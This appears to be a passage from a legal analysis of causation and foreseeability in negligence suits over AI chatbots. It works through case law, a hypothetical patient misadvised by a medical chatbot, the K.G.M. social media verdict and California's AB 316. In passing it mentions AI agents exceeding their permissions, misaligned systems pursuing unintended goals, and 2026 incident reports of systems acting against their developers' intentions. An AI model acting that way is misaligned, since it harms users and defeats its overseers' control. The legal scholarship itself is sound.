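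In California, a but-for cause can be a "substantial factor" even if its part in the injury was small. Defendants whose conduct was plainly a but-for cause have argued that their part was too small to be substantial. The Supreme Court of California rejected this argument in *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), because the size of a defendant's part should affect how much it pays, not whether it pays. Even "a very minor force that does cause harm" qualifies, according to a later ruling. So if a user was already close to a dangerous decision but would not have made it without the chatbot's reply, the reply was a substantial factor, even if its influence was small.

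*Rutherford* also created a special rule for asbestos. Medical science cannot identify which fibres started a cancer, so a worker need only show that exposure to the defendant's product contributed to the total dose and therefore to the risk. A plaintiff who used several chatbots before being injured might seek a similar rule. A court would have to extend *Rutherford* to allow it, and the case for doing so is weaker because conversations are easier to trace than fibres.

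In *Doull v. Foster* (2021), which FindLaw reproduces, Massachusetts's highest court called the substantial-factor test "unnecessarily confusing" and replaced it with the but-for test in most cases, including those with several alleged causes, as the Restatement (Third) had recommended. For diseases that build up gradually, English courts apply a rule closer to California's. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker had inhaled dust from two sources, only one of which was his employer's fault. The House of Lords held that he had to prove only that the dust from that source had materially contributed to his disease.

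### One of several defendants did it

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two men out hunting with the plaintiff both fired carelessly in his direction, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from. The chance was 50% for each hunter, just short of more likely than not, so on the ordinary rules he would have lost against both. The Supreme Court of California made each hunter prove that he had not fired the pellet. Neither could, and both were liable. (In the case of the merged fires, both fires burned the property. Here one of the hunters had done no damage to the eye at all.)

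Section 28 of the Restatement (Third) keeps this rule narrow. The plaintiff must sue everyone who might have caused the injury and prove that each was careless. For example, two AI agents from different companies might have access to the same hospital prescribing system. One changes a patient's dose, and the log records the change but not which agent made it. The patient could use *Summers* if both companies had neglected access controls, but not if only one had.

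*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) dealt with many more defendants. About 200 companies had made DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and some of the daughters of women who took it later developed cancer. By then few of them could find out which company had made their mother's pills. The Supreme Court of California let a daughter sue companies that together had supplied a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a part of the award equal to its market share, unless it could prove it had not made the pills her mother took. Some states adopted versions of this rule and others, including Illinois, refused.

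Dividing damages by market share worked for DES because the companies all made the drug to the same formula. A company with 20% of the sales had probably caused about 20% of the cancers, so over many cases it would pay for roughly the harm it had done. AI models differ too much for market share to match harm in this way. Suppose company A answers 60% of the medical questions put to chatbots and company B answers 40%. A's model gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 answers, and B's gives it ten times in 1,000. Of every 100,000 questions, A gives 60 dangerous answers and B gives 400. A would have to pay 60% of the damages even though it gave only 13% of the dangerous answers.

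Plaintiffs injured by an AI system usually don't need market-share liability. The DES plaintiffs had to look for pharmacy records from decades earlier, whereas a chatbot user can generally open the account and see which system said what. The closest match to DES would be several hosting companies running identical copies of an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, without keeping logs. Even then, a card statement would often identify the host.

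Other common-law countries are also cautious. English courts have largely confined their exception, from *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), to the asbestos cancer mesothelioma. In *Clements v. Clements* (2012), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a plaintiff to rely on increased risk only if the injury would not have happened but for the negligence of two or more wrongdoers and she cannot show which of them was responsible.

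### The victim lost only a chance

In a variation on Ana's case, 50% of patients like her end up disabled even with prompt care, instead of 30%, and the rate with late care stays at 75%. The variation also assumes that the alert would have reached the staff and that Ana would have gone to hospital. The formula for the but-for question then gives (75 − 50)/75, or 33%. She would probably have been disabled anyway, so her ordinary claim fails and she receives no damages.

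Some states let her claim the lost chance itself as the injury. The leading case is *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (Massachusetts, 2008), in which a doctor failed to diagnose a patient's stomach cancer and the patient died. The jury found that he had a 37.5% chance of survival at the time of the negligence, and valued the full loss from his death at $875,000. His estate recovered 37.5% of that, or $328,125, for the lost chance.

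Ana had a 50% chance of escaping disability with prompt care and a 25% chance with late care. She lost 25 percentage points, so she recovers 25% of $2,000,000, or $500,000.

Over many patients, awards of $500,000 add up to less than the harm the delay did. If doctors treat 100 patients late, 75 end up disabled, 25 of them because of the delay. At $2,000,000 each, the delay has caused $50 million of loss, but 75 awards of $500,000 come to only $37.5 million. The gap arises because the other 25 patients lost the same chance but stayed well, and courts do not compensate them. Awarding each disabled patient 33% of the loss would close the gap. The ordinary rule produces larger errors in both directions. It would give these patients nothing, while on the original figures (a 60% probability) it would give them $150 million for a delay that caused $90 million of loss.

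The House of Lords nevertheless refused to allow such claims in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). A doctor had told Mr Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was cancer, and the delay reduced his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. He lost by three votes to two. Lord Nicholls, dissenting, thought that losing a 45% prospect of recovery was as real a loss as losing a 55% one. Baroness Hale, in the majority, pointed out that defendants could use the same principle. If a patient recovers part of her loss when there is a 33% chance that negligence caused it, a defendant will ask to pay only part when the chance is 60%, and many people who now recover in full would get less.

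Canada's Supreme Court, like the English courts, rejected compensation for a lost chance in *Laferrière v. Lawson* (1991), while French courts have long allowed it. American states are split. Many AI suits are in California, whose Court of Appeal rejected the claim in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991). Massachusetts allows it under *Matsuyama*, but only for medical malpractice. Ana could argue there that a chain of clinics is a medical provider whatever software it uses, but she would have a harder time against the developer.

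### General and specific causation

When an injury builds up over months, the plaintiff may have to prove causation at two levels. General causation means that the alleged cause can produce this kind of harm in people, and specific causation means that it did so in the plaintiff. Ana hardly needs to argue general causation, because doctors already know that untreated brain bleeds get worse. Someone who claims that a chatbot made her depressed must prove both.

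Plaintiffs suing social media companies have already had to do this. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court is hearing their suits over Instagram, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok together. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), she ruled that the platforms were not "products" for product liability, but let the negligence claims continue. The companies later asked her to exclude all eleven of the plaintiffs' experts on general causation.

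Judge Kuhl's decision in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025) relied on *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), an appeal ruling about diesel exhaust and lymphoma. Population studies show only associations, so an expert has to judge whether an association is causal. The expert may do so without a published study that reaches the same conclusion, since otherwise the first victims of a new hazard would always lose. *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (Clough, 2025) reported that Kuhl admitted most of the testimony. But in *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), a court excluded an expert who had inferred from a single trial that a diabetes drug caused heart failure, and who had admitted that the trial's result could have been chance. *Garner* should help chatbot plaintiffs, who are suing before researchers have had time to study long-term effects, but *Onglyza*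 suggests that courts may exclude experts who rely on one early paper.

### *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube*

K.G.M. was 20 when her case became the first of these suits to reach a jury. It was a bellwether, a test trial that helps both sides estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth. The case didn't involve a chatbot, but it is the closest look any jury has taken at a digital product as one of many causes.

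The companies first tried to win on causation without a trial. Snap argued that K.G.M.'s records documented many other causes, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, argued that she had mental health problems before she used the app. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Judge Kuhl left both points to the jury. K.G.M.'s use of Snapchat and an expert's opinion that its features could cause such harms were enough for the claim against Snap to go to trial. This is weak evidence of specific causation, because the same could be true of a user who would have fallen ill anyway. The evidence on warnings was more specific to K.G.M., whose mother testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known of the dangers.

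The trial went ahead against Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube. Meta's lawyer took the jury through health records that described emotional abuse, bullying and body image problems, according to The Republic. A psychiatrist who had once treated K.G.M. attributed her difficulties mainly to family conflict, the Daily Journal's *Social media addiction trial nears close as psychiatrist cites family conflict* (2026) reported. The defence's psychiatric expert had interviewed K.G.M. for three hours and read more than 200 medical records, California Insider reported. She testified that K.G.M. would probably have had the same struggles without the platforms, according to the Daily Journal's *Defense expert says plaintiff used social media as coping tool* (2026).

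These two opinions have different legal effects. The treating psychiatrist's view left room for liability, because an app can be a substantial factor in an illness even when family conflict is the main cause. The defence expert's view, if the jury accepted it, meant that the platforms had made no difference.

On the other side, Kara Bagot, a psychiatrist who specialises in adolescent addiction, testified over four days about the addictive effects of social media. K.G.M. said she had not had the feelings associated with her body dysmorphia, a distorted view of her own appearance, before she started using social media and its filters.

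Kuhl told the jurors that a defendant could not avoid responsibility because "some other condition or event" was also a substantial factor, MLex reported. She also told them not to hold the companies liable for showing or recommending other people's content. Calvert (2026), in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling*, explains that this limit comes from Section 230, a federal statute that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The jury could consider only design and operation, including features such as endless scrolling and videos that play automatically. This made tortious-aspect causation difficult, because users encounter the design and the content together. Chatbot plaintiffs may avoid this problem because the company's own model generates the words, but they will still have to connect the injury to something the company did carelessly.

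The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days, Fortune (2026) reported, and found Meta and Google liable on March 25, 2026. According to the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), the jury found that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M., and that YouTube's failure to warn was also a substantial factor. The vote on negligent design and harm was 10–2, according to the Daily Journal. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% from Meta and 30% from Google, and another $3 million in punitive damages.

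Meta responded that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", the Daily Herald reported. The jury did not have to make that link. But the causation questions did not require it to decide how much of K.G.M.'s illness the platforms had caused, so the verdict is compatible with quite a modest contribution. Calvert quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board, which objected that K.G.M. had been exposed to domestic abuse and that most children on social media have no severe problems. The abuse is a serious alternative explanation. The second point is weaker, since smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it.

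Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reported that Kuhl refused on June 9 to order a new trial. *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from K.G.M.'s lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center, quotes her finding that there was enough evidence that Instagram's design features were a substantial factor. Meta and YouTube appealed in July. Calvert expects Section 230 to be a key issue, so an appeals court could overturn the verdict without addressing causation.

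Other plaintiffs' cases have continued. In April, Kuhl allowed sensitive evidence of alternative causes, according to the Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026). In August, she rejected another attempt by Meta to defeat the negligence claims before trial. MLex's *Meta denied judgment against claims in California social media addiction case* (2026) reported that, in her view, there was expert evidence of both general and specific causation. Settlements ended the second Los Angeles bellwether during jury selection, so the jury never heard the evidence on causation. Meta settled with one plaintiff, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported that Snap settled with two on November 2.

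## Foreseeability and how far liability reaches

Suppose Ana follows the chatbot's advice to rest, and while she is in bed the ceiling collapses and breaks her leg. If the alert step had been on, she would have been in hospital. The clinic chain's carelessness is therefore a but-for cause of the broken leg, but few people would think the chain should pay for it.

The but-for test has no stopping point. A leading American treatise, which Abungu quotes, puts it this way: "the consequences of an act go forward to eternity". Proximate cause is the rule courts use to stop somewhere. It has two main tests:

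- **Foreseeability.** Would a reasonable person in the defendant's position have anticipated this kind of harm?
- **Harm within the risk.** Section 29 of the Restatement (Third) limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. A court lists the dangers that made the conduct careless, then checks whether the actual injury is one of them. Switching off the alert was careless because patients with emergencies might get treatment late. Falling ceilings had nothing to do with it.

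The two tests usually give the same result. In the Restatement's example of when they don't, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. Anyone could foresee a child dropping something heavy, but handing over the gun was careless because she might shoot someone, so under section 29 the hunter is not liable for the broken toe. The Iowa Supreme Court adopted section 29 in *Thompson*, the trampoline case. It thought a jury could find that the couple should have known about strong September winds, and that a trampoline on the road was one of the risks of leaving it loose in the yard.

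### How broadly to describe the harm

Under either test, the result can turn on how someone describes the harm.

In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (New York, 1928), a railway guard pushed a passenger who was scrambling onto a moving train, and the man dropped a parcel of fireworks. The fireworks exploded, and some scales further along the platform fell over and injured Helen Palsgraf. Chief Judge Cardozo, for the majority, held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen danger to a woman standing that far away. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large, and that remoteness is a question of proximate cause. Palsgraf has a good case if the harm is described as "injury to somebody on the platform", but none if it is described as "injury to a distant bystander from a parcel that looked harmless".

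English and Commonwealth courts have focused on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, fouling the slipways of a nearby wharf. Hot metal from welding then ignited floating cotton waste, which set the oil on fire, and the wharf burned. The trial judge had found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that the defendant was not liable for the fire because fire damage was not foreseeable, even though the fouling was.

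Two later English-language rulings on burns are harder to fit together:

- In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (House of Lords, 1963), workmen left an open manhole in Edinburgh with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, and he fell in and suffered severe burns. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion. The House of Lords held the defendant liable anyway, because burns from a lamp were foreseeable and the explosion was only an unusual way of getting them.
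- In *Doughty v Turner* (Court of Appeal, 1964), a worker let an asbestos-cement lid slip into a vat of very hot molten liquid. A minute or two later a chemical reaction that nobody knew about made the liquid erupt, and it burned a man standing nearby. The employer was not liable. The court accepted that a splash was foreseeable, but treated the eruption as a different kind of accident.

If the court in *Doughty* had described the harm as "burns from hot liquid", the worker would probably have won. The cases may differ because the risk of a splash in *Doughty* had passed before the eruption, whereas the lamp in *Hughes* was still the source of the danger. Another possible explanation is sympathy for the injured child in *Hughes*. Abungu cites *Hughes* among several cases in which British courts have been generous to claimants with personal injuries.

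The cases support a rough rule that the kind of harm must be foreseeable but the exact mechanism need not be. No formula separates the kind of harm from its mechanism, and Lior notes that the Restatement leaves the choice to the factfinder's "judgment and common sense".

### One chatbot failure at three levels of generality

Suppose the developer investigates Ana's conversation and finds that the model treated her message as a question about tiredness because the brand name of her blood thinner resembles that of a herbal sleep remedy. If nobody had seen this error before, was her injury foreseeable?

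| Description of the harm | Foreseeable? |
|---|---|
| A model confuses a blood thinner with a sleep remedy and tells a woman with a head injury to rest | No |
| A medical chatbot fails to recognise an emergency, and the patient gets treatment late | Yes |
| An AI system gives a bad answer and somebody gets hurt | Yes |

The defence will prefer the first description, which makes the way the injury happened part of the harm that had to be foreseeable. *Hughes* is a good answer to that. But the third description is too broad, because it also covers the broken leg under the collapsed ceiling. If harm is described that broadly, nearly every injury involving AI is foreseeable and proximate cause no longer limits liability.

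Section 29 gives a reason to choose the middle one. The alert step is meant to catch urgent messages that the chatbot mishandles for whatever reason, and Ana's was such a message. The method works well here because her complaint is about a specific safeguard with a specific purpose. It helps less when the complaint is that a developer should have done more testing, because testing guards against many kinds of harm and the two sides can still dispute which ones count.

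### Foreseeability at three stages

Foreseeability can come up three times in one negligence case, and courts pitch it at a different level each time.

| Stage | What has to be foreseeable | Who decides in a US jury trial | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | A broad category of harm, in states that consider foreseeability here | Judge | Can carelessness in running a medical chatbot injure patients? |
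| Breach | A risk serious enough to justify the precaution | Jury | Was the danger of missed emergencies a good enough reason to leave the alert on? |
| Proximate cause | The kind of harm this plaintiff suffered | Jury | Is disability from late treatment the kind of harm the alert was meant to prevent? |

Abungu borrows an example from the law professor W. Jonathan Cardi to separate the last two. Two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent, because each exposes other people to the same range of dangers. What each driver hits matters only at the later stages of the case.

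Courts' use of foreseeability is messiest in duty rulings. Cardi surveyed the law of every American jurisdiction in 2011 and found that foreseeability was a factor in nearly all of their duty rulings. Most courts looked at the particular plaintiff's injury or risk rather than keeping to broad categories. A judge who does this decides, often before trial, much the same question that a jury would otherwise decide under breach or proximate cause. This gives an AI company an early chance to argue that nobody could have predicted what its system did.

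### Is AI too unpredictable for the test?

*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) is the best-known statement of the worry that no one can foresee what an AI system will do. Bathaee argues that models find patterns no human can visualise and reach solutions no human would have thought of. If the people who built a system cannot foresee its behaviour, it is hard to see how a court could expect a "reasonable person" to do so. Huberman similarly argues that harm caused by machines that learn may not trace back to wrongdoing by any designer, manufacturer or user. Bathaee proposes a sliding scale of liability rather than letting companies escape it. Liability for an autonomous system would depend on how transparent it is, what limits its creators or users placed on it and how closely they monitored it.

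The usual reply is that a company can foresee a class of failure without foreseeing the specific instance. Lior divides AI risks into misuse, malfunction and misalignment, where a system pursues goals other than the ones people gave it. She thinks misuse and malfunction cause little trouble for foreseeability. Misalignment is harder because experts constantly warn about it but can rarely say what form it will take. She would have courts describe it in general terms, since companies know about the problem and release their products anyway. Gabriel Weil has argued that foreseeability should require only that a developer could reasonably have anticipated the general type of risk. Maarten Herbosch takes much the same view of categories of harm in *Liability of AI Agents* (2025).

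This reply deals with most of Bathaee's worry, including the confused drug names in Ana's case. But Lior goes further than she needs to. She suggests that even the thought experiment in which an AI destroys the earth to make paperclips shows that catastrophic harm from AI is foreseeable. If a thought experiment is enough, it is difficult to think of an AI injury that isn't foreseeable. She also argues that companies will be properly deterred only if the harm is described in very general terms. That may be so, but it is an argument for holding them liable whether or not they were careless.

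Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, argues that words like "autonomous" and "unpredictable" can mislead people who are assessing whether existing liability rules are adequate. Kim thinks the main difficulty is that so many people's conduct lies between the design of a system and the harm. That fits Ana's case, where the chain's decision about the alert matters far more than how the model works internally.

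### Opacity as a design choice

Abungu accepts that modern AI is opaque but attributes this partly to developers' choices. Developers use transformers, the architecture behind today's chatbots, because they are more accurate than simple decision trees or written rules, which people can inspect. With reinforcement learning, a developer specifies a reward but not how the model should obtain it. In both cases, developers give up some understanding or control in exchange for performance. In Abungu's view, a company that made those choices should not escape liability by pointing to the resulting unpredictability.

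An obvious objection is that a developer who wants a chatbot can only choose whether to build an opaque one, because no transparent system is equally useful. A decision tree, for example, cannot hold a conversation about a headache. Abungu more or less concedes this by calling the risks of these choices inseparable from the benefits. A weaker form of the argument still holds. Developers who release a system knowing that they cannot predict the details of its behavior have at least foreseen that there will be surprises, and can plan for them with monitoring, limits and a human to call.

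Abungu would change the law only at the duty stage, and sorts the states into three groups:

1. Some, such as Oregon, effectively presume that the harm was foreseeable. Abungu would leave these alone.
2. Some, such as Iowa and Nebraska, presume a duty but let policy reasons defeat it. Abungu would accept only extraordinary reasons, such as national security.
3. Some, such as New York, look closely at the facts of each case before finding a duty. Here Abungu would substitute a category. The court would treat as foreseeable any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent that the defendant developed.

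The third group matters most. Abungu imagines a hospital whose AI agent schedules operations and wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer argues that nobody could have anticipated the error because it came from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. Under the fact-specific approach, a judge might accept this and end the case. Under Abungu's category, the family would get past the duty stage but would still have to prove breach and causation. Similarly, Kentucky moved towards categories because its judges had been granting defendants too many summary judgments.

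The torts scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to taking foreseeability out of duty. They argue, among other things, that nobody can take precautions against something they cannot anticipate. Abungu answers that foreseeability would still count under breach and proximate cause, and that easier access to court might push developers towards more transparent models. The first answer is convincing, but the second is speculative for the reason given about decision trees.

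Abungu's argument about the stage at which courts consider foreseeability is stronger than the one about opacity. Whether a particular AI error was foreseeable depends on test results, internal messages and expert evidence, and a plaintiff may have little of that when a judge rules on duty. OpenAI's no-duty argument in the Florida State University case comes at this stage. Abungu also thinks proximate cause needs no reform because juries already treat both sides fairly. But that claim is based on how the rules are written, not on data about verdicts, and a plaintiff can still lose on proximate cause because the chain of events was unexpected.

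The proposal would not help Ana much. It covers claims against developers over agents that work with little or no human oversight, but she is suing a deployer over a chatbot that answers questions.

### Who is in a position to foresee

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane asks who can foresee AI behaviour, rather than whether anyone can. People predict one another fairly well because they have similar bodies, experiences and culture. They apply the same instincts to chatbots, and assume that a fluent chatbot must also be sensible. Rane gives the example of an Anthropic model that ran a small office shop and stocked it with tungsten cubes, which no human shopkeeper would have done. Ordinary users cannot foresee behaviour like this, but a developer can if it spends the time and money on testing. Rane thinks developers currently have little incentive to do so.

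She would therefore have courts presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and that companies should not use AI where its decisions could seriously hurt people. A company could rebut these presumptions by publishing thorough behavioural tests, using independent testers and making its data available for checking. A new use for an existing model would need a fresh review.

The asymmetry is real, and it is a good reason not to expect Ana to see through bad advice. Two parts of Rane's argument are weaker. She writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish tests of how their systems could go wrong, but all three do. She also expects companies to share bad results in order to reduce their responsibility. Under ordinary negligence law, sharing them could increase it, because a company that publishes a failure rate has shown that it knew about the failure. Unless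 a court adopted her presumptions, the company's lawyers might well advise it to publish less.

### Can the AI's own action break the chain?

A defendant might concede that it built or ran the AI system but argue that the system then did something unexpected by itself, and that this was the real cause of the injury. Sections 5 to 7 deal with human acts that come between the defendant and the injury, but here the alleged intervening act is the AI's.

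The fact that an AI system is not a legal person does not by itself prevent its output from being an intervening cause. An extraordinary natural event, such as a flood, can relieve a careless defendant of liability. Unlike a flood, though, a chatbot's output comes from something the defendant made or chose to use, and a carmaker whose brakes fail cannot call the brakes an intervening cause. The court therefore has to consider what the developer and the deployer could have foreseen.

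The Canadian tribunal in the Air Canada case took this view. It called the airline's argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The tribunal awarded only about 812 Canadian dollars, and its decision does not bind American courts.

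The committee also wondered whether owners of a rogue AI might use a defence from employment law. Employers are liable for what their staff do at work, but not for a "frolic", when an employee goes off on business of their own. Lior's better reason for rejecting this defence is that responsibility should follow control. She also says that an AI agent cannot go on a frolic because it exists only to carry out the tasks its creators coded into it, but that is too simple for agents that learn methods nobody coded.

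### California's AB 316

California has settled part of this question by statute. Civil Code *section 1714.46*, added by Assembly Bill 316 and in force since January 1, 2026, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that the plaintiff blames for a harm, so it covers both developers and deployers. These defendants may not argue as a defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

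The section still allows a defendant to present "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and other evidence about "the comparative fault of any other person or entity". The definition of AI is broad, covering machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments.

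In Ana's case it would work roughly like this:

| The clinic chain's argument | Effect of section 1714.46 |
|---|---|
| The chatbot decided by itself to tell Ana to rest, so the chain is not responsible | Barred |
| No reasonable clinic would have foreseen that the chatbot might miss an emergency | Preserved (foreseeability) |
| Ana would have been disabled even with prompt care | Preserved (causation) |
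| The nurse or the developer was also at fault | Preserved (comparative fault) |

Legislators added the preserving clause late, in September 2025. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had complained that the bill might keep out any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to foreseeability, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of the amended bill, still described the bill's aim as blocking the argument that an AI "acted unforeseeably". That description doesn't fit the enacted wording, which expressly preserves foreseeability evidence, and a court should follow the wording.

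In a borderline case, a defence expert might testify that nothing in months of testing had suggested the model would behave as it did. The plaintiff will object that this amounts to the autonomy defence. The testimony should be admissible on whether the company could have foreseen the harm, but the company's lawyers should not then tell the jury that the model is to blame instead of the company.

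Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims, so the bill does not create strict liability, a risk TechNet also warned about. Its practical effect so far is probably small. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had won with the autonomy defence, and the Assembly analysis called the bill "largely preemptive", though the law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers have attempted the defence. The bill could matter more as companies hand longer tasks to agents and the gap between an instruction and the result grows.

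### What companies have published about their own systems

The owners of two ships damaged in the Sydney Harbour fire brought their own case, *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1966), and won. They had better evidence of what a reasonable person would have known than the court had in the first case about the fire. It showed that a competent ship's engineer would have known there was a small risk of the oil catching fire, and stopping the spill would have cost nothing.

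AI companies now publish much of this kind of proof about themselves. Developers release a system card with each major model, describing how they tested the model and what went wrong. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 includes results on errors in potentially urgent health conversations. A developer that measures such errors will have trouble arguing later that a missed emergency was unforeseeable.

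Incident reports are stronger evidence of foreseeability than controlled tests because they describe behaviour outside the test setting. OpenAI and Anthropic both issued reports in 2026 of AI systems acting in ways the companies did not intend. In 2024, a developer might have persuaded a court that such behaviour was too speculative to foresee, but it would now have to argue about how likely the behaviour was and what it should have done about it.

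A plaintiff who relies on these documents has to get three things right.

Courts judge foreseeability by what could be foreseen at the time of the careless conduct. A developer usually knows about an incident before it publishes a report on it, so a plaintiff injured in between could still use the report against the developer. A deployer that could learn of the incident only from the published report has a better excuse for not foreseeing the injury.

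Second, the kind of harm matters. A report about an agent that exceeded its permissions doesn't show that anyone could foresee bad medical advice. Calling both "AI misbehaviour" repeats the mistake of choosing too broad a description. Results on urgent health questions would be better evidence for Ana. The alert step itself would be better still, because whoever built an alert for urgent messages must have foreseen that some would need it.

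Third, an injury can be foreseeable even if the developer was not careless. A system card may list dozens of failures, some very rare. The jury still has to weigh how likely and how serious each one was against the burden of preventing it. A developer that found a problem, reduced it and warned its customers may have done all that reasonable care requires.

Companies may respond by looking less hard for problems. Negligence law partly guards against this, because it covers what a company should have known as well as what it knew, but a plaintiff can rarely prove what a test would have found if the company had run it. Legislation helps more directly. California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. But the final version left out several testing requirements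 from an earlier bill, so it does more to make companies report the problems they find than to make them look.

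## When the last act is the user's own

Ana stayed in bed because the chatbot told her to rest, but she could have ignored it. In most chatbot cases the user makes a choice after reading the last message. The company can argue that this choice is the legal cause of the injury, and that the company should therefore not be liable even if its own carelessness was a but-for cause.

Section 34 of the Restatement (Third) applies the harm-within-the-risk test as its general rule for intervening acts. When an independent act is also a factual cause of the harm, the defendant is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. If the defendant's conduct was careless partly because someone might act this way, the intervening act is not a superseding cause. Many courts still ask instead whether the act was reasonably foreseeable.

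Ana's clinic chain has a weak argument under either version. The alert step existed because a patient might believe a bad answer and stay at home, which is what Ana did. If she had felt better, driven to a party and crashed while texting, the chain would have a good argument that her own act superseded its carelessness.

### Suicide as a superseding cause

Courts long applied a special rule to suicide, treating it almost automatically as breaking the chain of causation. The leading case was *Scheffer v. Washington City Railroad* (1881), in which a passenger became insane after a train collision and later took his own life. The US Supreme Court held that the railroad was not liable for his death.

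The California Court of Appeal reconsidered the rule in *Tate v. Canonica* in 1960. Justin Tate's widow and children alleged that the defendants had threatened and humiliated him in front of friends, relatives and business associates until he became mentally disturbed and took his own life. The defence argued that suicide always breaks the chain of causation. Justice Duniway disagreed. He suspected that the older cases rested on an unstated assumption from English law, which had treated suicide as a felony and punished the family by confiscating the dead person's goods. Suicide had never been a crime in California, so the court felt free to choose a rule that fitted modern knowledge.

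Under the *Tate* court's rule for negligence, a defendant whose carelessness causes a mental illness may be liable if the illness produces an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. If the person understood the act and could have refrained, the suicide is an independent intervening act and the defendant is not liable. Some courts had asked only whether the person knew what he was doing. Duniway thought that test too narrow, because someone can know what he is doing and still be unable to stop. The trial judge in *Grant v. F. P. Lathrop Constr. Co.* (1978) gave jurors the *Tate* rule in almost the same words.

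This test is hard to apply to a death involving a chatbot, because experts must judge whether a person they can no longer examine could have resisted. They may have months of chat logs to work from, far more than they usually get, but the logs may show clear reasoning one day and despair the next. The family must also prove that the company's negligence caused the mental condition, which is harder to do if the person was already ill.

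A family that cannot prove an uncontrollable impulse might try to prove intent. Under *Tate*, a defendant who meant to cause serious mental distress is liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, even if the suicide was voluntary and unforeseeable. Duniway limited this rule to defendants who intended to injure, and excluded those who acted on purpose without meaning any harm. Lawyers suing AI companies often call the companies' design choices deliberate, but deliberately making a chatbot warm and agreeable to keep people talking is not the same as intending to distress them.

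Another exception to the rule applies when the defendant had a special relationship with the person who died. When a hospital takes in a patient who may harm himself and fails to guard him, courts do not treat his voluntary act as a superseding cause, because the hospital had a duty to prevent that act. The Supreme Court of California refused to extend this duty to pastors in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally had received counselling from pastors at his church who knew he had attempted suicide. His parents claimed that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no such duty, even if they can foresee a suicide. It also thought the causal connection was tenuous, since several doctors had seen Nally in his last weeks, often with the pastors' encouragement.

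*Nally* should help OpenAI against any claim that ChatGPT ought to have called for help. If a pastor who knows the man has no duty to refer him, it is hard to see why a software company should have one. The case is less useful against a claim that the chatbot made the user's condition worse, because the duty the court rejected was a duty to rescue.

Finally, the risk of suicide may be what made the defendant's conduct wrongful. Duniway expressly left open whether a negligent defendant could be liable for a truly voluntary suicide that was reasonably foreseeable. Under section 34, such a defendant could be liable. Tennessee's highest court took a similar view in *White v. Lawrence* (1998), where a doctor had told a woman to secretly add a drug that reacts badly with alcohol to her alcoholic husband's food. The husband drank, became ill and later took his own life. The court held that a suicide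 is not a superseding cause merely because it was deliberate, and that the main question was whether the doctor's negligence had made the husband's suicide foreseeable.

English courts have gone at least as far. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), the House of Lords held an employer liable for the suicide of a man who had become severely depressed after a factory accident six years earlier. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999), the police failed to prevent the suicide of a prisoner they knew might attempt it. He was of sound mind, but the police were still liable because they had a duty to guard against that act. The House of Lords then halved the damages for his share of the responsibility. American courts could use the same compromise in chatbot cases, although under *Tate* a California plaintiff would first have to overcome the rule on voluntary acts.

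### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Florida courts usually treat liability for suicide as a question of duty. A defendant is not liable for another person's suicide unless it owed that person a legal duty, which usually arises when the defendant takes the person into its custody or control.

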